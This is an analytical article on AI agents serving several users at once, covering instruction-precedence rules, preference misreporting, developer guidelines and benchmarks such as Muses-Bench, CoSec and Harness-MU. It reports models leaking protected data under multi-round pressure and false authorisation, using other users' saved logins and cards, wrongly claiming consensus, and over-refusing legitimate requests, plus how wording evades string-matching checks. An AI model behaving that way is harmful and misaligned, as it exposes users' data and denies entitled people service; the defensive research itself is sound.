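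The most direct defence is to give each user a separate cache. *Mirage* notes that this removes timing effects between users but loses the savings from reusing text they have in common. A separate cache for each tenant would lose less, because Dana and Ben could still share one. The vendor could also delay fast replies to hide which ones used the cache, but customers would then lose some of the speed that caching provides. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) examines the limits of hiding shared cache use in this way.

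*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) develops a third approach, which shares only text that isn't sensitive. The shop's standing instructions are the same for everyone and reveal nothing about any customer, so all prompts could share them. If the instructions take up 3,000 tokens and the customer's details 500, the shop would keep most of the savings. But the software has to keep sensitive text out of the shared part, even if a developer later adds the customer's name to the top of the instructions.

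## Whose instruction wins when users disagree?

Colleagues often give an agent conflicting instructions, while two companies that share a vendor's software rarely do, because neither has a say over the other's data. Suppose Ben is in charge of the company's budget spreadsheet. On Wednesday Dana tells the agent to freeze it, because she has to present the figures to the board on Monday. An hour later Ben asks the agent to correct the travel line. Dana, Ben and the agent may all edit the sheet, so every permission check passes. Those checks only determine whether someone may have a thing done, so the agent also needs a rule of precedence to determine which of two permitted instructions it follows when it can't follow both.

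In a second case, Dana tells the agent to shut down a test server to save money. Dana is the most senior person in the channel, but Chen runs the server and has told the agent to keep it on until the next software release. If the agent uses the requester's permissions, the server will probably reject the command, because Dana has no rights on it. If the agent uses its own permissions, it can shut the server down for anyone who asks, so Chen's work depends on a rule about whose instruction takes precedence.

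### Five possible rules

Some conflicts disappear on a closer look. The agent could save Ben's correction in a copy and leave the original alone, which might satisfy both him and Dana. In the prompt for one of their tests, Yang and colleagues tell the model to satisfy all instructions that don't conflict and to apply a ranking only to those that do. For the remaining conflicts, a company could choose among these rules:

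| Rule | Dana wants a freeze, Ben wants an edit | Dana wants Chen's server off |
|---|---|---|
| The higher rank wins | Freeze | Off |
| The person in charge of the task or resource wins | Edit | On |
| The most recent instruction wins | Edit, until Dana writes again | Off, until Chen writes again |
| Everyone affected must agree | The agent neither locks nor edits the sheet | On |
| A human decides | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |

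Rank is easy to apply because most companies already have an organisation chart. Yang and colleagues gave their invented executives an authority level of 9 or 10, managers 6, senior specialists 4 and interns 1. Rank works well in their example of a chief executive who halts a project that an engineer wants to continue, because the project is within the chief executive's remit. It gives a poor result in the server example, and it can't settle a disagreement between a senior engineer and a senior data scientist, who are both at level 4. An outside contractor like Gia may not be on the chart.

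Giving priority to whoever is in charge of the sheet or server protects Chen's server, but it also lets Ben edit figures that Dana is about to present. The company can fix this if it divides responsibility by type of action. Ben could decide what the sheet contains, and Dana could decide when it is final. Dana could also cap spending on Chen's servers and let him choose which one to shut down.

Following the latest instruction makes sense when one person changes their mind. In a group, it lets whoever writes last decide, so Dana and Ben could keep reversing each other's instructions.

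Requiring consent protects people from surprises, but it favours the outcome that follows if the agent does nothing. Ben could still correct the sheet by hand, so Dana would not get a real freeze. In a large channel, the company would also have to define who is affected. Otherwise, one person on holiday could block every action.

Asking a human to decide can handle cases that nobody foresaw. But that person must have authority over both sides, and the agent needs to know what to do until they reply. If the reply comes on Tuesday, Dana will already have presented the figures. While it waits, the agent should probably choose whatever is easiest to undo. An extra day of server costs, for example, is a small loss compared with a ruined test.

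For most companies, the best default seems to be dividing responsibility by type of action and referring a dispute to a person when that division doesn't settle it. Rank is still useful for choosing that person.

### What the weights hide

The first section gave Yang and colleagues' formula for an agent with several principals:

maximise Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C, Π)

Here wᵢ is the weight on user i's utility Uᵢ, and F is the set of actions that the policy Π permits. Besides access rights, the policy includes precedence constraints, which rule out any action that satisfies a lower-authority request instead of a conflicting higher-authority one.

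If the policy ranks Dana above Ben, the precedence constraint removes every action that breaks the freeze, so Dana's instruction wins whatever the weights are. The agent uses the weights only to choose among the remaining actions, for example to decide whether to save Ben's correction in a copy.

Now suppose the company has no precedence rule and relies on the weights. The freeze is worth 9 to Dana and nothing to Ben, and leaving the sheet open is worth 10 to Ben and nothing to Dana. The freeze wins if

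9 × w(Dana) > 10 × w(Ben)

so Dana needs a weight at least slightly more than 1.11 times Ben's. But the 9 and the 10 have no common unit. If Ben rated his wishes on a scale up to 100, the effect would be the same as multiplying his weight by ten. Equal weights therefore don't treat people equally until the company has also decided how to measure what each of them wants.

A single weight per person also stays the same whatever the dispute is about, so Dana's counts as much for Chen's server as for the budget. The company could vary the weights by action, but it would then have to decide who is in charge of what, just as it would to write a responsibility rule.

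Weights are also a clumsy way to express strict rank. Suppose everyone rates actions in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and Dana's slightest preference should beat the strongest wishes of n colleagues who share a weight w. Then

w(Dana) > 10 × n × w

which is 30 times her colleagues' weight in the budget channel and 990 times in a channel of a hundred people. A precedence constraint has the same effect without such numbers. Finally, the sum includes only users. Employees whose salaries are in the payroll file have no weight in it, so the policy has to protect them.

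Yang and colleagues use a different rule for weighing users in each of their three tests. When instructions conflict, an order of authority determines which one wins. Access to a protected resource depends on a list of authorised people, regardless of rank. In meeting scheduling, everyone has equal weight, but the time must suit all required attendees. The tests therefore measure whether models comply with a stated policy, and the researchers leave the general problem of weighing people's preferences to future work.

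They also call their fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and one version of the test gives authority to the task's owner, whatever their job title. They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that people can audit, based on ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions. A policy based on seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities.

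The deploying company is the natural body to write such a policy. Economists study a related problem called common agency, in which several principals each offer incentives to influence one agent. A freelancer whose two clients disagree can compare what each pays, but an AI agent has no fees to compare. Yang and colleagues expect that an agent that also lacks a rule may favour assertive wording or whoever speaks most often.

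### Why users gain by exaggerating

The formula assumes that the agent knows what each action is worth to each user. In practice, the agent has to learn this from people who want to influence the result.

In an assistance game, a machine acts for a person and must learn what they want from their behaviour. The two share a goal, so the person has every reason to be honest. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. The machine then pursues a combination of their interests, such as their total welfare or the welfare of whoever is worst off, but each person pursues only their own interests and so has a reason to mislead it.

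Suppose the agent could also freeze the budget sheet on Friday, which gives Ben two more days. The options are worth this much to each of them:

| | Freeze now | Freeze on Friday | Leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum | 9 | 13 | 10 |

With equal weights and honest answers, the agent freezes the sheet on Friday. But if Ben claims that a Friday freeze is worth nothing to him, the sums become 9 for freezing immediately, 7 for Friday and 10 for leaving the sheet open, so the agent leaves it open. Ben gets 10 instead of 6, and Dana gets nothing. Dana can respond by claiming that only an immediate freeze will do and that it is worth 10. The sums are then 10, 0 and 10, and Friday, the best option for the two of them together, has the lowest score.

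Could a cleverer procedure remove the temptation? Fickinger and colleagues call a procedure straightforward if everyone has one strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. They write person h's total payoff as

U = α × (value to h of their own demonstrations) + (1 − α) × (value to h of what the machine then does)

A demonstration is something the person does while the machine watches and learns. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives this learning phase. The paper uses a theorem Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to show that, if α is small enough, a procedure that doesn't involve chance is straightforward only if one person chooses the outcome, which the paper calls a dictatorship, or if there are only two possible outcomes. Straightforward procedures that do involve chance can only be random mixtures of similar procedures, such as drawing lots for who decides.

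A chat message takes almost no effort to write, so α is close to zero in the budget channel. Gibbard's theorem gives the company a reason to let one person decide each matter, whether by rank or by responsibility. If Dana alone decides about freezes, Ben can't gain by exaggerating and Dana has no need to. But the agent will freeze the sheet on Friday only if Dana chooses that, and she would rather freeze it now. A vote between freezing the sheet now and leaving it open would also give no one a reason to misstate their preference, but it would rule out freezing it on Friday.

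The theorem covers only procedures that must work for any preferences people might have. It shows that someone can gain from strategic behaviour in some situation, not that this happens often. Fickinger and colleagues found one such situation in a small simulation. Two people each showed the machine a route across a grid, and the machine used both routes to infer what to aim for. The second person did best by showing the honest route with one partner, but did better with a misleading route when the partner had different preferences. A solver calculated the misleading route, so the simulation shows that the incentive exists but gives little evidence about whether office workers would discover it.

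### Making exaggeration expensive

Fickinger and colleagues get around the theorem by making people experience the consequences of the preferences they express. In their model, each person chooses an action T times and receives the real benefit of each choice, while the machine sees only the choices. The machine then counts each person's most frequent choice as their vote and carries out the winning action once.

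Suppose the sheet needs a freeze every week, and the agent first lets Ben decide what happens for T weeks. To disguise his favourite, he would have to choose something else in at least half of those weeks. His favourite is worth 10 and his second choice 6, so each false choice costs him at least 4. The final decision can gain him at most 10. Lying therefore can't pay if

4 × T / 2 > 10

or T > 5. In general, the paper requires T > 2C/ε, where C is an upper limit on the value of anyone's favourite and ε a lower limit on the gap between their first and second choices. Under these conditions, honesty is everyone's best strategy, no one person decides, and there can be more than two outcomes.

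This method requires a long learning phase. Ben would need six weeks of demonstrations before a decision that lasts one week. If the decision lasted a year, he could gain up to 520 by lying, so the learning phase would have to exceed 260 weeks. When the learning phase is as short as the final phase, people can still manipulate the result, but less often than in an ordinary vote. For three voters and three options, demonstrations remove the opportunity to manipulate the result in one ninth of all possible sets of preferences, according to the paper's calculations.

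Honest demonstrations also leave out important information. Dana would always freeze the sheet at once and Ben would always leave it open, so the agent would never learn that Friday is acceptable to both. The paper proves that a machine that learns only people's favourites can keep losing value for as long as it runs. It proposes carrying out a person's choice only if they haven't chosen it before, so that they have to reveal their second and third choices as well. This limits the loss without eliminating it, and the worst-case loss grows with the number of options.

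Another approach from economics, which the paper mentions, is to charge people for the harm they cause others. Without Ben, the agent would freeze the sheet now, which is worth 9 to Dana. If Ben is honest and the agent waits until Friday, Dana gets 7, so Ben pays 2 and keeps 4 of his 6. If he lies and the sheet stays open, Dana gets nothing, so he pays 9 and keeps 1 of his 10. The charge makes honesty better for Ben, but the company would need a currency in which to collect it.

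Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that they applied their methods to fairly simple problems. A later paper with almost the same title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), develops the idea of having people first work for their own benefit, which reveals what they want. Such methods could suit frequent, low-stakes choices, such as the format of a weekly report, but they don't suit the decision to shut down a server, which the agent can do only once.

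### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

AI developers publish documents on how their models should treat conflicting instructions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes three types of principal: Anthropic, operators (who build products with Claude), and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though Anthropic says this "is not a strict hierarchy", because users have some entitlements that operators can't override. A person's role in the conversation determines their type. If Dana and Gia both write to the agent in the channel as users, Dana's job as finance director doesn't make her an operator.

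The constitution's description of these three types doesn't rank one user above another, but it lets operators do so in several ways. They can restrict what users may change, or give a user the same trust as an operator. They can also tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupation, which would be risky in a channel where Gia could claim to be an auditor. Some people in a conversation may not be principals at all, such as the other party when Claude translates for someone. Claude should consider their interests but needn't follow their instructions. A company could have Claude treat Gia as a non-principal.

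One passage in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* resembles the responsibility rule. Claude should respect a user's right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". Chen's server is outside Dana's purview, so this would count against her order. But Anthropic's example involves a single user who wants a bug fixed in a particular way, and Claude can't tell from a name in a channel who runs which server. When people's roles are ambiguous, Anthropic asks Claude to use discernment and says it will probably provide more detailed guidance. Anthropic also cautions in the preface to the online edition that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

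OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on the fixed ranking by role described in the first section. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the chain of command, and OpenAI kept it in the edition of 27 October 2025. Dana and Ben are both users, so they again rank equally.

Within a level, later instructions override earlier ones, but *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, puts another tie-breaker first: explicit instructions override implicit ones. Ben's request to correct the travel line is as explicit as Dana's freeze and came later, so Ben would win. If he had asked only for a report with up-to-date figures, the edit would have been implicit, and the freeze would stand. Dana's order to shut down the server would also win, because she wrote after Chen. These results apply a general rule for conflicting instructions to a group, but a model might reasonably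 infer from the context that Dana and Ben are different people with different responsibilities.

### A policy for the budget agent

Under either document, the company can settle such disputes in the agent's standing instructions, which rank above what users write. For the budget channel, they could include:

```
Budget sheet, content:             Ben decides
Budget sheet, freeze or unfreeze:  Dana decides
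Edits requested during a freeze:   save as proposals
Test servers:                      Chen decides
Monthly spending limit:            Dana decides
No rule fits:                      change nothing, ask the operations director
```

Dana gets her freeze, and the agent keeps Ben's correction as a proposal that she can accept before Monday. The server stays on, but Dana can lower the spending limit. If she does, Chen has to decide what to shut down. The policy doesn't require anyone to assign a number to what Dana or Ben wants.

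The company also has to decide who may change the list, or Dana could take charge of the servers by adding a line to it. The model may still fail to apply a written policy, since models make more mistakes when users' requests conflict.

The agent should also tell Ben that his correction is waiting, or he may assume the board will see the right figure. This can be delicate if Dana requested the freeze in a private message. In Yang and colleagues' design, each user receives updates only on their own requests and on changes they are allowed to see. The agent could therefore tell Ben that the sheet is frozen until Monday and that it has saved his edit, without repeating what Dana wrote.

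## How well do models keep users' rights apart?

A written policy, like the one for the budget agent, helps only if the model applies it to the right person every time. Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues first published in April 2026, measures how well models do this. The prompt always names the users and states the rules, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models can find out who is really speaking.

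### Three tests

The scenarios take place in invented companies. Each employee has a job, an authority level, a temperament and an attitude to security, which ranges from strict to relaxed.

In the first test, two to ten users send the agent instructions. Some of these conflict, and the user with more authority should win. In 304 scenarios the model only has to list the instructions it accepts. If A is the set it accepts and V the set it should accept, its selection score is

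F₁ = 2 |A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|)

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. Suppose three instructions are valid and the model accepts those three plus one that it should refuse. It scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or about 86%. In another 1,298 scenarios the model carries out the instructions, and a program checks simple requirements such as a limit of 100 words.

In the second test, the model controls access to a protected resource, such as a salary database. Its prompt contains the resource and a list of the people who may have it. In 216 scenarios, users on and off the list talk to the model for up to ten rounds. Those not on the list may ask directly, claim a false authorisation, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who get nothing, and the usefulness score is the share of authorised users who get the full content.

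In the third test, the agent arranges a meeting, again in 216 scenarios. In half of them everyone states their availability at the start, and in the other half the agent has to ask. The agent succeeds if the final time suits everyone who must attend. The model DeepSeek-V3 simulates the users in the second and third tests.

Human raters scored 60 cases from those two tests on a scale from 1 to 5, with three raters per case. The scenarios averaged 4.18 for plausibility. The average was 4.67 for whether the agent's response broke the stated policy or goal, so the failures the raters saw were mostly real.

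### Privacy and refusal

A model that refused everyone would score 100 for privacy and 0 for usefulness, so neither score means much without the other:

| Model | Privacy | Usefulness | Gap between authorised and unauthorised users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
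| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 91.0 |

The last column is the share of authorised users who got what they asked for minus the share of unauthorised users who got something. A model that treated everyone alike would score 0.

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaks information, but it fails about two in five legitimate requests. In the budget channel, it would withhold payroll from Gia and often from Dana. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, is much better at distinguishing legitimate requests from those it should refuse, and it has the highest average score across all the tests.

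The gap treats a leak and a wrong refusal as equally bad, which few finance directors would. Suppose a leak costs k times as much as a wrong refusal, and both kinds of request are equally common. For 100 of each, the cost is

- GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.1k + 39.6
- Claude Sonnet 5: 8.9k + 15.9
- GLM-5.3: 1.9k + 7.1

GPT-5.6 Sol is then a better choice than Claude Sonnet 5 if k is above about 2.7, but better than GLM-5.3 only if k is above about 18. A company might well set k that high when salaries and an outside contractor are involved, but is unlikely to do so for meeting notes.

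The scoring counts a reply as a leak only if it contains a marked secret, such as a password, or openly grants access. So it probably misses indirect leaks, such as the answers to Gia's series of yes-or-no questions about a salary. Each user also has a private session with the agent, so the test resembles direct messages more than a shared channel. It doesn't cover leaks that occur because Gia can read an answer meant for Dana.

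### Ten rounds of questions

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much older model, fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth round and stayed there. Most models' scores fall fastest in the first six rounds. A company that tests its agent with one forbidden question per user would therefore miss most of these leaks.

In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to give an unauthorised user access to a vault, then revealed the vault's session ID when the user invented a pretext. It still insisted that direct access was prohibited, applying the rule to the vault but not to the information inside it.

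Yang and colleagues compared the first and last replies of five models within the same conversations. All five became more useful to authorised users as the conversation went on, but all except GPT-5.2, which leaked nothing, also leaked more. Persistence seems to make models refuse less, whether or not refusal is justified. Gemini 3 Pro's usefulness score, for example, rose from 66.4 to 73.2, while its privacy score fell from 99.9 to 99.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell the most, from 98.6 to 77.8, and by the end it had leaked something in 36% of conversations.

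### Alone with the attacker

Some of that decline could come from the attacker's persistence alone, without any confusion between users. To separate the two, the researchers reran the same episodes with only one person speaking. The standing instructions, the scripted attack and the number of rounds stayed the same. They did this for four models:

| Model | Privacy with others present | Privacy alone | Usefulness with others present | Usefulness alone |
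|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell 20.2 points over the conversation when others were present, but only 6.6 points when it was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, leaking in 32% of episodes when alone with the attacker but never in a group.

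GPT-5.2 may refuse far more requests of every kind when several people are talking. This is a simpler explanation than the one Yang and colleagues suggest, that legitimate users remind the model of the policy while attackers in the group make it refuse too much. The gap between authorised and unauthorised users supports it, because the gap changes much less than either score, from 68 points when users are alone with the model to 60 in a group. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gap falls from 90 points to 76, so this model does get worse at keeping users' rights apart. GPT-5.2 printed secrets for 99.5% of authorised users when nobody else was there, which answers the possible objection that some models just won't print secrets.

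Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *MuPPET* that GPT-5.5 leaked private details in 26.7% of group conversations but 14.2% of equivalent one-to-one conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also leaked more in groups, but GPT-5.2 did not. The assistant in the study writes a single reply for the whole group, which may account for part of the difference. Either way, a company can't predict how a model will behave in a group channel from a test with one user.

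### When instructions conflict

Nearly all models carry out instructions less accurately when users disagree, and Yang and colleagues conclude that this conflict substantially impairs them. Accuracy falls from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 92.4% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-397B.

Conflict between users may not explain why models score lower in the conflict scenarios. GPT-5.2 scored 88.4% when users' instructions were compatible and 77.3% when they conflicted. In a control test, the model received single requests from the same scenarios, without the other users' instructions. The requests taken from the conflict scenarios came only from users with the highest authority, so the model should have carried them out in either case. It scored 86.4% on requests from the compatible scenarios and 77.7% on those from the conflict scenarios. Most of the gap remained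 without any disagreement between users, so for this model the conflict scenarios probably just contain harder tasks.

Qwen3-30B is a better example of harm from conflict between users. Its score rose from 60.2% to 71.2% when the other users' requests were removed, and GPT-4o-mini's rose by 5.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 73.6% to 66.5%, perhaps because the other requests contained useful context. Nobody has run this control on GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.3, so it isn't clear how much of their loss comes from the conflict.

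Gemini 3 Pro's selection score was 97.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9%. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1%. It accepted fewer than half of the instructions it should have accepted, which is consistent with its tendency to refuse in group settings.

### Job titles and written policies

A company that gives Chen final authority over his servers needs a model that will put his instructions about them above Dana's, whatever their titles. Yang and colleagues tested this with 368 scenarios in which the person with the most junior title, often an intern, had the highest authority. The prompt explained that authority depended on responsibility for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower than in scenarios where title and authority matched, while the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B changed by less than one point. So most of these models can follow a rule based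 on responsibility, but at least one still gives some weight to seniority.

The researchers also added a written policy to the prompt, with a verified list of users, their roles and their authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7 | 68.0 | −5.8 (−9.7 to −1.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9 | 81.4 | +3.4 (−0.8 to +7.6) |
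| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5 | 45.5 | −4.0 (−9.0 to +1.2) |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2 | 67.5 | +7.3 (+2.1 to +12.5) |

Only the first and last changes are clearly more than chance, and they are in opposite directions. The prompt without the policy already gave everyone's authority level and said that the higher level wins, so the test measures what a longer policy adds, not what happens without any rule. A company would still be wise to test its policy text on the model it uses.

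Removing the lower-ranking users' requests before the model saw them didn't reliably help either. GPT-4o-mini's score rose by 15.3 points and Qwen3-30B's fell by 5.2, though the second change could be chance. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) summarises a similar result from an older test of company permissions, in which GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted. Systems such as *Harness-MU* (2026) rely less on the model by having ordinary software check each reply for protected text.

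### Arranging meetings

Scheduling meetings was the hardest of the three tests. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 80.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 69.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68.5%. Success rates fell as groups grew from two people to twenty, and most models did worse when they had to ask people for their availability. Some models didn't ask. In one conversation, a participant told Llama 3 70B that he couldn't do Wednesday at 10:30, and the model announced a consensus on that time.

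To find out how much of the difficulty comes from dealing with several people, the researchers had one organiser answer for everyone from the participants' calendars, keeping the constraints the same. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models tested. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when availability was known from the start.

Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. They are probably right, but the simulated users may also make the task harder. When GPT-4o-mini played the participants instead of DeepSeek-V3, success fell by 3 to 28 points because it followed its negotiating instructions less reliably. A group of simulated people has more chances to behave inconsistently than one organiser with a calendar, so part of the gain may come from removing unreliable simulated users. The absolute success rates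 are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would do with real colleagues.

### Asking the right colleague

An earlier benchmark, PeopleJoin, tested whether an agent can gather information from colleagues for one user (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025, *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*). It split databases among 2 to 20 simulated employees and set 500 questions. The agent saw only short and sometimes misleading descriptions of what each employee knew. Some employees could only refer the agent to someone else, and 9% of the questions had no answer.

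| Method, with GPT-4 Turbo | Answer score out of 100 | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Contact nobody | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| Send everyone the same question once | 34.6 | 11.4 |
| Choose whom to ask, and follow up | 54.8 | 9.0 |

The agent did well at recognising unanswerable questions (87.5) but badly when a colleague referred it to someone else (38.0). In a sample of 40 imperfect answers, the most common fault was that it hadn't contacted everyone it needed to. The second most common was that it asked questions so badly worded or narrow that people wrongly concluded they had no relevant information.

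These faults resemble the ones in Muses-Bench's meetings, where agents also stopped before they had asked everyone. GPT-4 Turbo is now very old, and newer models would probably score higher. PeopleJoin also doesn't test access rights, because only one user has a request and the others only supply facts in one-to-one chats. Its most useful contribution here may be its check with real people. In 100 of the tasks, a human played one colleague, and the agent scored 50, compared with 44 when all the colleagues were simulated. This is some evidence that simulated users are a reasonable substitute for real ones, at least for simple questions of fact.

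### Using another person's login

Muses-Bench has no scores for GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 models, and the newest models in its controls are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, but on a related problem. Its agents shared one memory that held the logins of 99 invented users. Searching that memory brought up somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps a task needed, but the agents rarely used those logins.

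The researchers then made the mistake much easier. They replaced the requester's own login for one app with another person's valid login and varied only the wording around it. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other person's account:

| Model | Login record, no owner | Record with the owner's name in a tag at the end | Note about an earlier session, no owner | The same note, naming the owner |
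|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |

The record's heading described the logins as coming from "my previous sessions", so an agent that used one was arguably doing as it was told. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, since they differ only in whether the owner is named. Across seven models and two sets of tasks, adding the owner's name cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1.

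A general rule worked less well. When the researchers told the agent to use a stored login only if it belonged to the requester, misuse of the unlabelled records fell from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek, but only to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5. This agrees with the mixed effect of written policies in Muses-Bench. The results also suggest that it would help if software labelled each stored item with its owner when saving it, provided the label is correct. When the memory wrongly listed the requester as the owner, the agents often used the login again.

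Ordinary tests can miss this kind of error. In one run, DeepSeek bought the right earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine of the task's checks. Because So and colleagues designed the situation to provoke misuse, in a single simulated environment, their figures don't measure how often it happens in companies. Misuse nearly disappeared when the requester's own login was also in memory.

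### Finished tasks with leaks in them

Tests of complete agents, with files, tools and lasting memory, confirm that an agent can finish its task and still violate someone's rights. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of agent program and model in 208 scenarios in which someone tries to extract protected information. In 112 of them, the groups and permissions stay fixed. In the other 96, people first join, leave or change roles, or whole groups merge, split, or start or stop sharing information. OpenClaw with Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.7% of the legitimate tasks and disclosed protected information in 29.3% of the scenarios. With Qwen 3.8 Max, it completed 96.2% and disclosed information in 47.1%. The same model also behaved differently in different agent programs, so a score for a model alone doesn't show whether a product built on it is safe.

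The agents in *CoSec* often failed to act when a permission was withdrawn, or carried protected data through an old workflow. Muses-Bench can't detect such failures because its lists of authorised users never change. In *PiSAs* (2026), a partly shared memory store made answers more complete but raised the rate at which information reached the wrong users from 11.0% to 36.5%.

In *WeClawArena* (2026), each user has a separate agent, and the agents work together under attack. Of 757 runs that completed the joint task, 117 also harmed one of the users. Invalid claims of authority, consent or approval made up 400 of the 1,152 successful attacks, the largest group.

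*CLASHarness* (2026) tests how agents deal with false claims from other agents. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.8% of the individual checks, the best of any model, but only 18.6% of the hard tasks from start to finish. The conflicts are between agents, not between people with different rights, so the result is only weak evidence of how Astra would manage a shared channel.

All of these tests use invented people. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) studied employees who had a real agent in their team. One employee had put an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues, when they asked, that it was going well. The agent then posted the link. Everyone in the team could already open the folder, so a benchmark that checks replies against an access list would have marked this as correct.

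## What can be enforced outside the model?

A rule in the prompt is one more piece of text from which the model produces its next action. If the budget agent's standing instructions say that only Dana may see payroll, the model will probably apply the rule, but nothing forces it to. Suppose it holds firm in 99.9% of the cases in which someone else asks for payroll. Over 1,000 such requests, the chance of at least one leak is

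1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

if the requests are independent of each other. An attacker can do better, because a wording that worked once will probably work again.

A rule in ordinary software compares values:

```
if requester not in payroll_readers: refuse
```

Gia gets the same result whether she phrases her request politely, urgently or cleverly, because the program doesn't read the phrasing. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) makes this argument against relying on defensive prompts, which make known attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that new ones will fail.

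Software can compare only facts that it receives as data, such as a user ID or a list of readers. If its developers overlooked a case, it gets that case wrong every time. It also gives little protection if the model supplies those facts, as with the hotel tool that let the model name the hotel.

### Harness-MU

*Harness-MU* moves several decisions about users' rights into software around the model. Suppose Dana and Gia both ask for the salary list:

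1. Before any model runs, a program called the Gatekeeper looks up what each user may have and fixes it in a record. Dana's record includes the protected payroll text and Gia's doesn't.
2. The Mediator writes a plan for each user, which is to grant Dana's request and to refuse Gia's but offer her something harmless.
3. A separate model call, or Worker, answers each user. Dana's Worker receives her conversation and her plan, but not Gia's conversation.
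4. The ComplianceChecker searches each reply for protected text that its recipient may not have. If it finds any, it replaces the reply with a fixed refusal.

Steps 1 and 4 are ordinary code. The Mediator is a model, and only its prompt forbids it to grant access to an unauthorised user. If it made a mistake about Gia, the final check would be the main remaining safeguard.

The researchers tested this design on the access-control scenarios from Muses-Bench:

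| Model | Privacy, standard agent | Privacy before the final check | Privacy after it | Usefulness, standard agent | Usefulness, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.926 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.597 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.940 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.697 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.589 |

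### A perfect score by design

The perfect privacy scores follow almost entirely from how the test counts leaks. It has a list M of protected strings and counts a leak if a reply r to an unauthorised user contains one of them:

leak(r) = 1 if some m in M occurs in r

The final check searches for the same strings and blocks every reply that contains one, so any model would score 1.000, even one that tried to disclose everything. The result confirms that the code works, but it doesn't measure how much Gia could learn.

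If the list contains "56,000", the check stops "Ben earns 56,000 dollars" but not "Ben earns fifty-six thousand". It also lets through all five yes-or-no answers that Gia could use to narrow down a salary. The researchers acknowledge that disguised wording could get past a search for words, and suggest tracking information flow in later versions.

The scores before the final check are almost the same as the standard agent's, so the plans and separate contexts apparently did little for privacy. The leaks at that stage also suggest that protected text had reached Workers serving people who weren't allowed to see it. A company could keep payroll out of those contexts, for example by using token exchange so that the payroll system itself rejects Gia's query.

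The gain in usefulness is more convincing. The final check only removes text, so it can't have caused the gain, which must come from the plans, the separate contexts or both. Yang and colleagues' test with a single speaker supports the separate contexts as a cause, because models were also more useful in that test, though most of them didn't leak less.

But *Harness-MU* doesn't report a test of separate contexts without the plans. When a plan includes an instruction to grant Dana's request, the Worker doesn't have to make the decision that overcautious models get wrong, so the plans may account for much of the gain. A reply also counts as "useful" if it contains at least one protected string, so Dana's would count even if it gave her only one salary out of ten.

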